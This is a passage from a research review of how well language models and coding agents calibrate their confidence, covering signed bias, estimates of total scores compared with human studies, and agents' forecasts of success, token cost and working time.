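Lee concludes that mean confidence is a trait of the model. Across four versions of the task, average confidence ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each model's individual confidences stayed fairly close to its average. These confidences were little help in judging whether a particular answer was right. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, and the other two models showed no clear relation. The study used only three texts, so it doesn't show how common such biases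 are elsewhere.

If a model's confidence barely changes, its bias depends almost entirely on its accuracy. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt said that the answers came from a community-college biology exam. If its confidence stayed near its average of 68%, this removed nearly all of its underconfidence. To forecast the direction of its bias, such a model would mainly have to predict its accuracy.

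A model's usual level of confidence does not carry over to every task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several of the same models on reading charts and on answering financial questions from a folder of documents. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% confidence on both, far above the 64% it stated in Lee's blind test. Moran and Whiting found more consistency between benchmarks, but they only asked models whether they could answer and did not ask for a probability.

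In the document test, the folder held the relevant files either alone or among many irrelevant ones. The next table shows signed bias in points, with accuracy in parentheses, for the two models whose full results by confidence level Sánchez reports in the main text.

| Task | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | −8 (97%) | +1 (97%) |
| Relevant documents only | +2 (89%) | +16 (83%) |
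| Relevant documents among others | +8 (81%) | +19 (79%) |

Claude Fable 5 is miscalibrated in opposite directions on charts and cluttered folders, so a single forecast for the whole model would be wrong on one of them. The document results are less reliable than the chart results. Sánchez, who works at a company that builds such tests, audited the automatic grader and found that several conclusions were sensitive to it. Provisional regrading reduced the number of wrong answers, which would also reduce the measured overconfidence.

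Overconfidence was also very large in a test on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each, before trying them. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled only 9 problems, or 10%. Its forecasts still helped somewhat to distinguish the problems it settled from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.71. The design favors overconfidence, because the model listed only problems that it rated highly, and it had probably overrated many of them.

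These three studies give 17 signed measurements: six from Lee's blind test, six from the chart quiz, four from the document test and one from the conjectures. The 87% rule predicts the direction correctly in 15 of them, compared with 12 for always forecasting overconfidence. If overconfidence and underconfidence are weighted equally, the rule scores 92% and the constant forecast scores 50%. In both cases where the rule is wrong, the bias is less than 3 points.

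The rule depends on each model's accuracy, which a forecaster does not know in advance. An outsider could use the average accuracy of other models instead. On Lee's blind test and the chart quiz, this gives the right direction in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 11 using the model's own accuracy. The two extra failures are Claude Fable 5, which did well on Lee's task when most models did badly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stated 98% confidence on the chart questions but got only 84% right, when the others averaged 96%. A model's knowledge of itself would be most useful when its accuracy differs from that of other models, as in these two cases.

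### Where the rule fails

Models can be underconfident on hard questions that look impossible to answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 private multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which no one could answer without having been in a particular place or seen a particular object. One is about the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. On these questions, strong models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right much more often than that. The prompt may have encouraged the low confidence because it described 25 as a random guess.

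Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in the benchmark, including logic about physical objects and recalling exact words from books. It was right 76% of the time overall, so the 87% rule would have forecast overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was severely overconfident on the same physical and word-recall questions and slightly underconfident on unknowable questions. With only 50 questions of each type, the measured sign of a small bias could easily be wrong, but the contrast between these two models is large, and a forecast based only on question difficulty would miss it.

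Newer versions have since replaced Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They may not err in the directions measured for the older models.

### Results that leave out the direction

Many evaluations publish only the ECE. The size of the signed bias can never exceed the ECE, but the ECE does not show whether the bias is positive or negative. Readers can work out the sign if a study also reports mean confidence and accuracy.

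In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured DeepSeek Flash's confidence in two ways on 99 trivia questions. When the model stated its confidence along with each answer, its expected calibration error was 0.029, so its bias was at most 3 points either way. When they showed it the same answers afterwards and asked how likely each was to be right, its estimates averaged 78%, but 91% of the answers were right, so it was underconfident by 13 points.

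Marking errors can also reverse the apparent direction of miscalibration. Automatic marking put DeepSeek Flash's accuracy at 86%, but Meyer and colleagues raised it to 91% after checking the answers marked wrong and dropping one disputed question. Compared with the 86% figure, the confidence the model gave with its answers would have looked too high.

There is little evidence on whether models are over- or underconfident in languages other than English. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters in seven languages. The models were best calibrated in English, significantly better than in every other language except French. They were also less accurate in most of the other languages, so the hard-easy effect would suggest more overconfidence there. But the results by language include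 only ECE and other unsigned measures, which don't show the direction of the error.

Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of difficult academic questions. The calibration error Scale Labs reports for it also doesn't show whether models are overconfident or underconfident, because it is based on squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 with the top score, 55.5%. That score shows the exam is still hard, but not whether the model's confidence was too high.

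Developers' reports describe some relevant behavior without measuring bias. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Signed bias can't be calculated from this change without stated probabilities to compare with the results, though the greater willingness to answer may look like overconfidence.

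## Tests that ask a model for its total score

Using the 87% rule requires knowing a model's accuracy. One way to estimate it before grading any answers is to ask the model how many questions in a set it will get right. Psychologists have long asked people the same question.

### Why people's totals differ from their confidence

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, gave 80 German students two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%, and after 50 questions they estimated how many they had got right. Their confidence averaged 67%, but only 53% of their answers were right. Their estimated totals, however, were too low by only about one question in 50. This gap between confidence in single answers and the estimated total is called the confidence-frequency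 effect.

Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by saying that the two judgments draw on different experience. A person asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants thinks about German cities and looks for a clue, such as whether only one of the two has a team in the top soccer league. Among large West German cities, that clue pointed to the bigger city 91% of the time, so someone who relies on it can reasonably be about 91% confident. But quiz writers like misleading pairs, and the clue fails more often on those. A person asked for a total score thinks about how they did on earlier quizzes, which also included trick questions.

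If this is right, the result should reverse when nobody has picked the questions for difficulty. The same students also compared the populations of every pair of cities in a random sample of 25. This time their confidence nearly matched their accuracy (71% against 72%), but their estimates of their total scores were too low by about nine questions in every 50. Of the 80 students, 71 underestimated their score.

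A second experiment, with 97 new students, tested whether instructions would remove the gap. It remained even after the students learned that, for example, 70% of the answers they rated at 70% should be right. When asked later, 67 students estimated that some of the answers they had rated at 100% were wrong. Most explained that they had been certain of each answer but knew that a few would be wrong and could not tell which. The gap shrank by about 12 percentage points when students estimated a total after every two questions instead of every 50, probably because they could still remember their individual confidences. A language model that can see its earlier confidences in the prompt could likewise base its total on them, which would make the two judgments agree without making either more accurate.

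Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that most supposed errors of this kind do not violate probability theory, because the probability of a single event differs from a relative frequency. Other psychologists replied that people's estimates of frequencies have large biases of their own. The city totals are an example. It is also unclear how much trick questions contribute to overconfidence. When Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones, the students were just as overconfident on them. This shows that the subject matter was not the cause, but difficulty alone would explain the result about as well as trick questions would.

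Don Moore, a co-author of the study by Michael and colleagues, proposed a more general account with Paul Healy in 2008. As Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, people have imperfect information about their own performance, so their estimates stay too close to a middling score. For example, someone might expect 60% on a typical test and adjust that estimate only halfway toward their true score. They would then estimate 45% on a hard test where they score 30%, and 75% on an easy one where they score 90%. Moore and Healy found that estimates of other people's scores stay even closer to the middle. If this account is right, estimates of a total score also show a hard-easy effect, so asking for the total is not guaranteed to give a better answer than averaging the confidences.

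### The difference as an implicit forecast

Suppose a model has mean confidence $\bar{c}$ and accuracy $a$ on a set of questions, and estimates that it will get a share $e$ of them right. Its implied forecast of its bias is $\bar{c} - e$, and its actual bias is $\bar{c} - a$.

Suppose a model answers ten chemistry questions, stating a confidence of 0.90 on five and 0.70 on the others, for a mean of 0.80. In a separate conversation, it estimates that it will get 9 of the 10 right. Its implied forecast of its bias is $0.80 - 0.90 = -0.10$, or underconfidence. If the model gets all 10 right, its actual bias is −0.20, so the forecast was in the right direction but too small. If it gets 7 right, its actual bias is +0.10, so the forecast was in the wrong direction.

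The implied direction is right whenever the estimate and the actual score fall on the same side of the mean confidence. The size is only as good as the total, because

$$(\bar{c} - e) - (\bar{c} - a) = a - e.$$

If a user shifts the confidences by the implied forecast, the mean confidence becomes $e$ and the remaining bias is $e - a$. The shift therefore reduces the size of the bias only if the estimated total is closer to the actual score than the original mean confidence was.

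The students' results can be read the same way. The next table gives percentages, with biases in points. For the second experiment, it uses the students who estimated totals after every 50 questions.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Right | Estimated right | Implied forecast | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, first experiment | 67 | 53 | 51 | +16 | +14 |
| Cities, first experiment | 71 | 72 | 53 | +18 | −1 |
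| General knowledge, second experiment | 71 | 57 | 52 | +19 | +14 |
| Cities, second experiment | 79 | 75 | 64 | +16 | +5 |

The students implicitly forecast overconfidence of 16 to 19 points every time, although their actual bias ranged from −1 to +14. This was a good forecast for general knowledge, but they forecast nearly the same bias for the city questions. Their totals therefore show that they generally expected to be overconfident, not that they could tell one set from another.

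### Totals with and without answering

Xu and colleagues gave a similar test to three models from 2024: Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The multiple-choice questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The expert questions came from GPQA and were written by specialists who had or were working toward a doctorate.

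The experiment measured confidence in several ways, three of which are relevant here. In the first, the model answered a question and stated its confidence in that answer. In the second, it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In the third, it read ten questions and, without answering them, estimated how many it could answer correctly. It answered those questions in response to a separate prompt.

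The table shows the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level, in points, recomputed from the results for each combination.

| Model | Confidence per question | Count after answering | Count without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The paper appears to have swapped the averages for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which affects one of its headline figures. Asking GPT-4o to estimate its total score without answering the questions lowered its average error by 43% compared with asking for its confidence on each question. The published figure of 58% belongs to Claude 3 Sonnet.

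The improvement came entirely from the harder questions. On physics, chemistry and expert biology, the count without answering had a lower error than confidence per question for every model (21 of 21 cases). On high-school and college biology, where the models answered about 87% to 96% of questions correctly, its error was higher in five of six cases. For Llama-3-70B on college biology, the error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points. Since the model was right 90% of the time, most of that error is probably underconfidence. Xu and colleagues warn that the method may make models underconfident on easy tasks.

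Llama-3-70B's count was roughly 17 points below its confidence per question on college biology and at least 30 points below it on expert physics, assuming that its confidence in physics erred almost entirely upward. The count therefore responded to difficulty more than the confidence did, although it was too low on easy questions. If the prompt had simply made the models more cautious about everything, the lower estimates would also have helped where confidence was far too high and hurt where it was about right, but a uniform reduction would not explain the larger gap in physics.

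Two more sets of 100 questions, which required written answers, show the effect of difficulty more clearly. Xu and colleagues report GPT-4o's average confidence on these sets, so the implied forecast can be calculated directly.

| | NQ-open | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when stating confidence per question | 74% | 31% |
| Mean confidence per question | 77% | 87% |
| Count after answering | 78% | 78% |
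| Count without answering | 75% | 25% |
| Implied forecast, from the count without answering | +2 | +62 |
| Actual bias of confidence per question | +3 | +56 |

Before answering, GPT-4o gave totals that implied almost no bias on one set and enormous overconfidence on the other, and both were close to the truth. After answering, it estimated 78% on both sets, although it got only 36% of the SimpleQA questions right in that condition. The count without answering was itself 11 points too low on SimpleQA, where accuracy was again 36%. (The paper lists an ECE of 6 for it, which is impossible with a gap of 11 points.)

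This is good evidence that GPT-4o could forecast the size of its overconfidence, at least on two sets of questions that differed greatly in difficulty. It is weaker evidence about direction, because GPT-4o was overconfident on both sets. No model's confidence per question was clearly too low on any set of science questions, so always forecasting overconfidence would have predicted the direction about as well.

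It is less clear why answering would raise the estimate. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer takes over the model's processing and leaves it with a habitual level of confidence. Models may also favor their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models separately rated their confidence in each of the four options to a multiple-choice question, and the ratings should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method, when each option appeared as the model's own answer, and to between 135% and 243% when it appeared as the user's. Such a preference would inflate a total estimated after answering much more than one estimated before.

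### Chatbots and people on the same tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people in five studies. The first two asked for predictions of future events, and several of the chatbots estimated their scores well. ChatGPT-3.5 predicted the winners of American football games over nine weeks, getting 66.4% right and estimating 67.1%. Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. The 502 human participants were slightly underconfident, getting 60.6% right and estimating 58.7%.

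Before the 2024 Oscars, Gemini predicted the winners of nine awards in 15 separate runs. It got 6.13 right on average, and its average estimate of its own score was also 6.13. ChatGPT-3.5 got 5.20 right and estimated 5.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few runs. People got 3.65 right and estimated 4.29, so they were overconfident.

In the other three studies, Cash and colleagues asked for the total before and after the main round. Everyone first did a few practice items and learned the correct answers. One study used a game like Pictionary, in which players guess what a quick sketch shows. Another used trivia questions that were hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The third used questions about grades, course ratings and bookstore prices at an unnamed university. The table gives average numbers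 of right answers.

| Task | Participant | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
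| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini's Pictionary result is the most extreme. After seeing the correct answers to five practice sketches, it predicted that it would get 10 right in the main round. It recognized fewer than one sketch in 20, then estimated that it had got more than 14 right. ChatGPT-4's first forecast was better than most people's, but it raised its estimate by nearly three after a round in which it did about as well as it had predicted. People's estimates became more accurate after they played the same game.

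The models' estimates improved after the task in only three of the ten comparisons: Claude 3.5 Sonnet on trivia, and Claude 3.5 Haiku on both trivia and university questions. In six they became less accurate, and for GPT-4o on trivia the change was negligible. Cash and colleagues attribute the difference between models and people to experience during the task, such as the feeling of struggling to recall a fact, which they presume language models lack. Haiku does not fit this explanation well, since its estimates improved on both sets of questions. The models also received no grades during the main round, so their later estimates could improve only if they had learned something about the questions' difficulty by working on them.

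The estimates did not follow the differences between models either. On trivia, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the four models but gave the lowest estimate before the round. It was underconfident both before and after. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate before the university questions was also slightly too low. The other eight estimates given before a task were too high, so always forecasting overestimation would have been right 80% of the time.

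These numbers show whether a total was too high or too low, but calculating the implied forecast of bias also requires the mean confidence per question, which the main text does not report. The people who answered the trivia questions could not state a confidence below 50%, but their later estimates of their total scores averaged only 44%. They therefore implicitly forecast overconfidence of at least 6 percentage points, the same direction as the German students.

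Cash and colleagues also compared overconfidence question by question. In Pictionary, people and ChatGPT-4 were overconfident on largely the same words (correlation 0.91). On trivia, people's overconfidence was almost unrelated to any model's, but most pairs of models were overconfident on similar questions (correlations between 0.41 and 0.83). Another model might therefore be better than a person at forecasting where a model will be overconfident.

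The results come from 30 runs of each model on the sketches and 100 on each question set. Runs of one model tend to resemble each other, so they are weaker evidence than results from the same number of people.

### Estimates by subject from newer models

*LADDER* tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on multiple-choice questions in 20 MMLU subjects. Each model stated its confidence in every answer and separately estimated its accuracy in each subject without seeing a record of its past answers. The main results give the signed error of these estimates and the ECE of the stated confidences, which together can be used to roughly calculate the implied forecast.

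The calculation uses the ECE to estimate the bias of the eight models that were right less than 85% of the time. This assumes that their confidence was too high, which is almost certain because more than 90% of their wrong answers had a confidence above 70%. For the ten more accurate models, the direction of the bias is unknown, but the ECE limits its size to 7 points. The table shows seven of the 18 models, with all differences in points.

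| Model | Accuracy | Bias of stated confidence | Estimated minus actual accuracy | Implied forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | about +36 | −3 | about +39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | about +26 | +25 | about +1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | about +20 | +5 | about +15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | about +13 | +1 | about +12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | −2 to +2 | −23 | +20 to +25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | −3 to +3 | −6 | +3 to +9 |
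| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93% | −5 to +5 | −68 | +64 to +73 |

The implied forecasts of GPT-5.4 and Llama-3-8B matched their actual overconfidence almost exactly. Qwen2.5-7B's estimated totals and its confidences overestimated its accuracy by about the same amount, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest implied forecast, although its confidence was nearly right. It estimated an average accuracy of about 25% in subjects where it answered 93% of the questions correctly.

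The eight less accurate models were overconfident, and for all of them the estimated accuracy was closer to the truth than the stated confidence, though only barely for Qwen2.5-7B. Shifting their confidences by the implied forecast would therefore have reduced the bias. The ten more accurate models were already well calibrated, and the same shift would have increased the bias for at least eight of them. All ten underestimated their accuracy, six by more than 15 points. They may have learned about language models mostly from descriptions of older and weaker ones, but no experiment has tested this.

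The estimates may have been poor partly because the models had too little information about the questions. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's predictions of its own rates of behavior correlated with the measured rates at 0.04 when it saw an abstract description of the test and at 0.24 when it saw the exact questions. GPT-4o had seen the SimpleQA questions before it gave its very accurate estimate of its total. The newer models estimated their scores for whole subjects, and nobody has published the same comparison for them with the questions shown.

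The models' estimates for each subject also did little to distinguish one subject from another. In a smaller test, *LADDER* gave six setups of models with tools eight questions per subject. It used the accuracy on the first four questions, pooled over all subjects, as a simple prediction for the other four. The models' estimates by subject predicted those results better than this single number in only one of the six setups.

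## Forecasts by coding agents before, during and after the work

The most accurate models in the LADDER tests predicted lower exam scores than they got. When models forecast their own programming work, nearly all the errors are overestimates of how well they will do. Barkan and colleagues studied these forecasts in three settings: before a single task, over a series of tasks with money at stake, and after every step of a long task.

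### Before the work

The first experiment used 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with automatic tests. A model read each problem and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving the problem in one attempt. It wrote the program in a separate conversation. The forecasting prompt called a failure after a confident prediction "a very costly mistake", but did not warn against overconfidence as such. Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families still predicted a higher success rate than it achieved.

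Most of the models discriminated better than chance. Only the Claude family improved with general capability. Overconfidence fell at every step from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, and the AUROC tended to rise, although most Claude models still discriminated less well than several GPT and Llama models. Overconfidence would also shrink if only accuracy rose, so the decline is not evidence that the stronger models knew the direction of their bias. Barkan and colleagues did not ask any model which way its estimates would err.

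### The contract game

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor and received nine offers in turn, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each offer, it stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. It earned a dollar for a correct program and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. The model learned the results of only the contracts it accepted, and the whole record stayed in the prompt.

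Barkan and colleagues drew the offers from 271 tasks that all their models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They listed all $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks and filled each position with a random task of the right kind. Every offer therefore had an even chance of success, regardless of the offers before it. A model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per offer.

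Every model's average predicted success was still above 50% at the ninth offer. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth offer it accepted only about half the contracts, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

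Some of this persistence could be reasonable. If a model initially expects to solve 80% of tasks and gives that expectation the weight of ten earlier results, then after four successes and four failures it would count 12 successes in 18 and expect 67%. A selective model also sees a higher success rate than it would if it accepted every task. If half the tasks are solvable, and it accepts 70% of those and 30% of the rest, 70% of its accepted contracts succeed. Neither point explains why GPT-4.1's forecasts barely changed, since it took most contracts and saw many failures. It may have judged each new problem by its text alone, much as the German students felt certain of individual answers while knowing that a few would be wrong.

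Profit can rise without better estimates. Suppose half the tasks are solvable, and a model states 0.90 on 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and 0.70 on all the others. Its average is 0.80, so its bias is +0.30. If it accepts every contract it rates above 0.50, it takes them all and earns nothing. If it accepts only those above 0.80, it takes half of them and earns 20 cents per offer. Its bias and AUROC are the same in both cases. The real results looked similar, since the profitable models improved their AUROC only slightly and gained mostly by accepting fewer contracts.

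### Distrust of its own estimates, or dislike of risk

A contractor that took its stated probabilities at face value and maximized average profit would accept every job it gave more than a 50% chance of success. If it demands 80%, it may be risk-averse, or it may be treating its stated 80% as a real chance of 50%. The second case would be an implicit forecast that its confidence at this level is 30 points too high, and the contractor would be correcting that bias in its decisions but not in its stated probabilities.

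Barkan and colleagues interpret the choices in the second way. For each level of accumulated profit $w$, they looked for the confidence threshold $p_T(w)$ that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the choices. They then assumed that a model is indifferent between accepting and declining at the threshold, so that its utility function $u$ satisfies

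$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \bigl(1-p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

If $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, a threshold of 0.8 at zero profit gives $u(-1)=-4$, so losing a dollar would matter four times as much as winning one. All the models were estimated to be risk-averse at every level of profit. On this account, acceptance can fall sharply after a small drop in stated confidence, because many contracts move from just above the threshold to just below it.

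The equation assumes that a model believes its stated confidence. A risk-neutral model that privately discounts its stated confidence could make exactly the same choices as a risk-averse model that doesn't. Profit in this game equals successes minus failures, so a threshold that changes with profit could reflect either the model's attitude to risk or learning from past results. Most models were less risk-averse once they had lost more than two dollars, meaning they accepted contracts at a lower stated confidence than before. This counts against learning, because a model that had learned to distrust its stated confidence should have required higher confidence, unless it had already lowered its estimates by then.

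A bet with known odds could separate the two explanations. Suppose a model declines a contract it gives an 80% chance of success, and the researcher then offers the same stakes on a random draw with an 80% chance of winning. The model should decline the draw too if it is risk-averse, but accept it if it declined the contract because it discounts its own estimates.

The caution may also have come from the instructions. Barkan and colleagues told the models to decline any contract they were not confident about, and added that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", so the models did not have to discover the direction of their error. A contractor could also have played the game perfectly by knowing only which tasks are hard for language models in general, because all the models had solved the solvable tasks and all had failed the others.

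### During the work

The third experiment used agents, models that work through a task in steps by calling tools such as a command line. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to fix 499 real software bugs from a test called SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each bug. The model estimated its chance of success after every call and gave a final estimate after submitting its work. Barkan and colleagues told the models that the accuracy of these estimates was what counted.

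All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten at the tasks, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. Their confidence then gradually rose on the tasks they were failing, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than the rest.

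*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. The table gives the signed bias of each model's estimates in percentage points.

| When the estimate was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
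| Before the work | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| A quarter of the way | +32 | +65 | +31 |
| Halfway | +28 | +58 | +10 |
| Three quarters of the way | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| After the work, ordinary review | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| After the work, search for bugs | +26 | +40 | +20 |

The way the researchers asked may explain the difference. Barkan and colleagues had the model rate its own work in the same conversation. Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished work to a second agent running on the same model and asked it to consider signs of confusion. The tasks and most of the models also differed.

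Claude Opus 4.5 became underconfident at the three-quarter mark. Its confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop didn't come from spotting its failures. When it reviewed finished work, it was overconfident by 34 points. A forecast of the direction of its miscalibration would therefore have to specify when it is asked for its confidence. Even so, 17 of the 18 biases in the table are positive, so a constant forecast of overconfidence would have missed only one.

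Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the bias in all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount for good and bad solutions (11 and 12 points). A statistical correction fitted to the graded results brought that model's ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Since the model's AUROC was only 0.58, the correction probably gave almost every solution a probability near 35%. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

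A second opinion from another model would not have exposed the error. For 87% of the tasks, the three models agreed before the work began on whether success was more likely than not, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were right.

### Good for ranking, poor as probabilities

Agents that search the web for answers can be very overconfident and still rank their own attempts well. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models difficult research questions and asked for their confidence at every step. The models' confidence averaged 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. These gaps of 46 and 34 points almost exactly match the published expected calibration errors, which can happen only if the models were overconfident at practically every confidence level.

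The final confidence nevertheless had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with at most 0.60 halfway through. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents changing course. An agent may be confident in one line of search, then abandon it and succeed or fail with another. On one set of web questions, 87% of attempts included at least one such change. Agents changed course less often in command-line work, where earlier edits limit later choices, and the halfway AUROC there was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

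Users can benefit from the confidence ranking even if they don't trust the numbers as probabilities. For example, Li and colleagues used 90% confidence as a cutoff and restarted every search that ended below it. They got more right answers for a similar number of steps than when they had the agent stop and reflect during the search.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from tests on online shopping, simulated household chores and copies of real websites. The confidence scores can help rank attempts, but users should recalibrate them before reading them as probabilities. All five models succeeded less often than their stated confidence implied. Part of that gap may arise because Matsnev defines confidence as the agent's belief that its next action brings the task closer to completion, but compares it with success on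 the whole task. An agent can rightly be 90% sure of its next click and still be likely to fail the task.

Even the ranking is unreliable. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 on shopping but 0.42, worse than chance, on the copied websites. On the household chores, one way of combining an agent's confidences over a whole attempt gave an AUROC of 0.91, but using random numbers instead did equally well. This is because failed attempts took more steps and the combined score falls with each step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the difficulty of the task from the quality of the attempt. After training, its agent could recognize from the first step which household tasks it would fail, but was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

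### Forecasts of cost and time

Agents also tend to underestimate how much their work will cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models inspect the code for each of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and forecast how many tokens they would use. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token. All eight models forecast too few, especially for reading, since an agent rereads its growing record at every step. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39. Chance limits how accurate any such forecast can be, because the most expensive of four runs at the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task.

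Seeing part of the work does not remove this optimism. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, web search, software repair and a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own run up to a given step and asked it to estimate a range for the resources it still needed, or to state that success was impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, ranges that missed the actual amount were more often too low than too high, at every stage. In runs that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

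The late warnings had some value. According to Lin and colleagues, stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But a simple projection from the costs so far often predicted spending in the warehouse as accurately as the model did.

Forecasts of working time err in the opposite direction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, and timed the agents in separate runs with no time limit.

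| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual time | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Share of forecasts that were too long | 63% | 66% | 83% |

Most of these runs were short, so the result may not hold for work that takes hours. But it shows that agents are not optimistic about everything. An agent that assumed all its forecasts were too optimistic would usually be right about success and tokens but wrong about minutes. Researchers could build a test with errors in both directions by having a model forecast all three for the same tasks, then asking it which way each forecast will err. None of these studies asked a model that last question, and for success alone "too high" would almost always have been the right answer.

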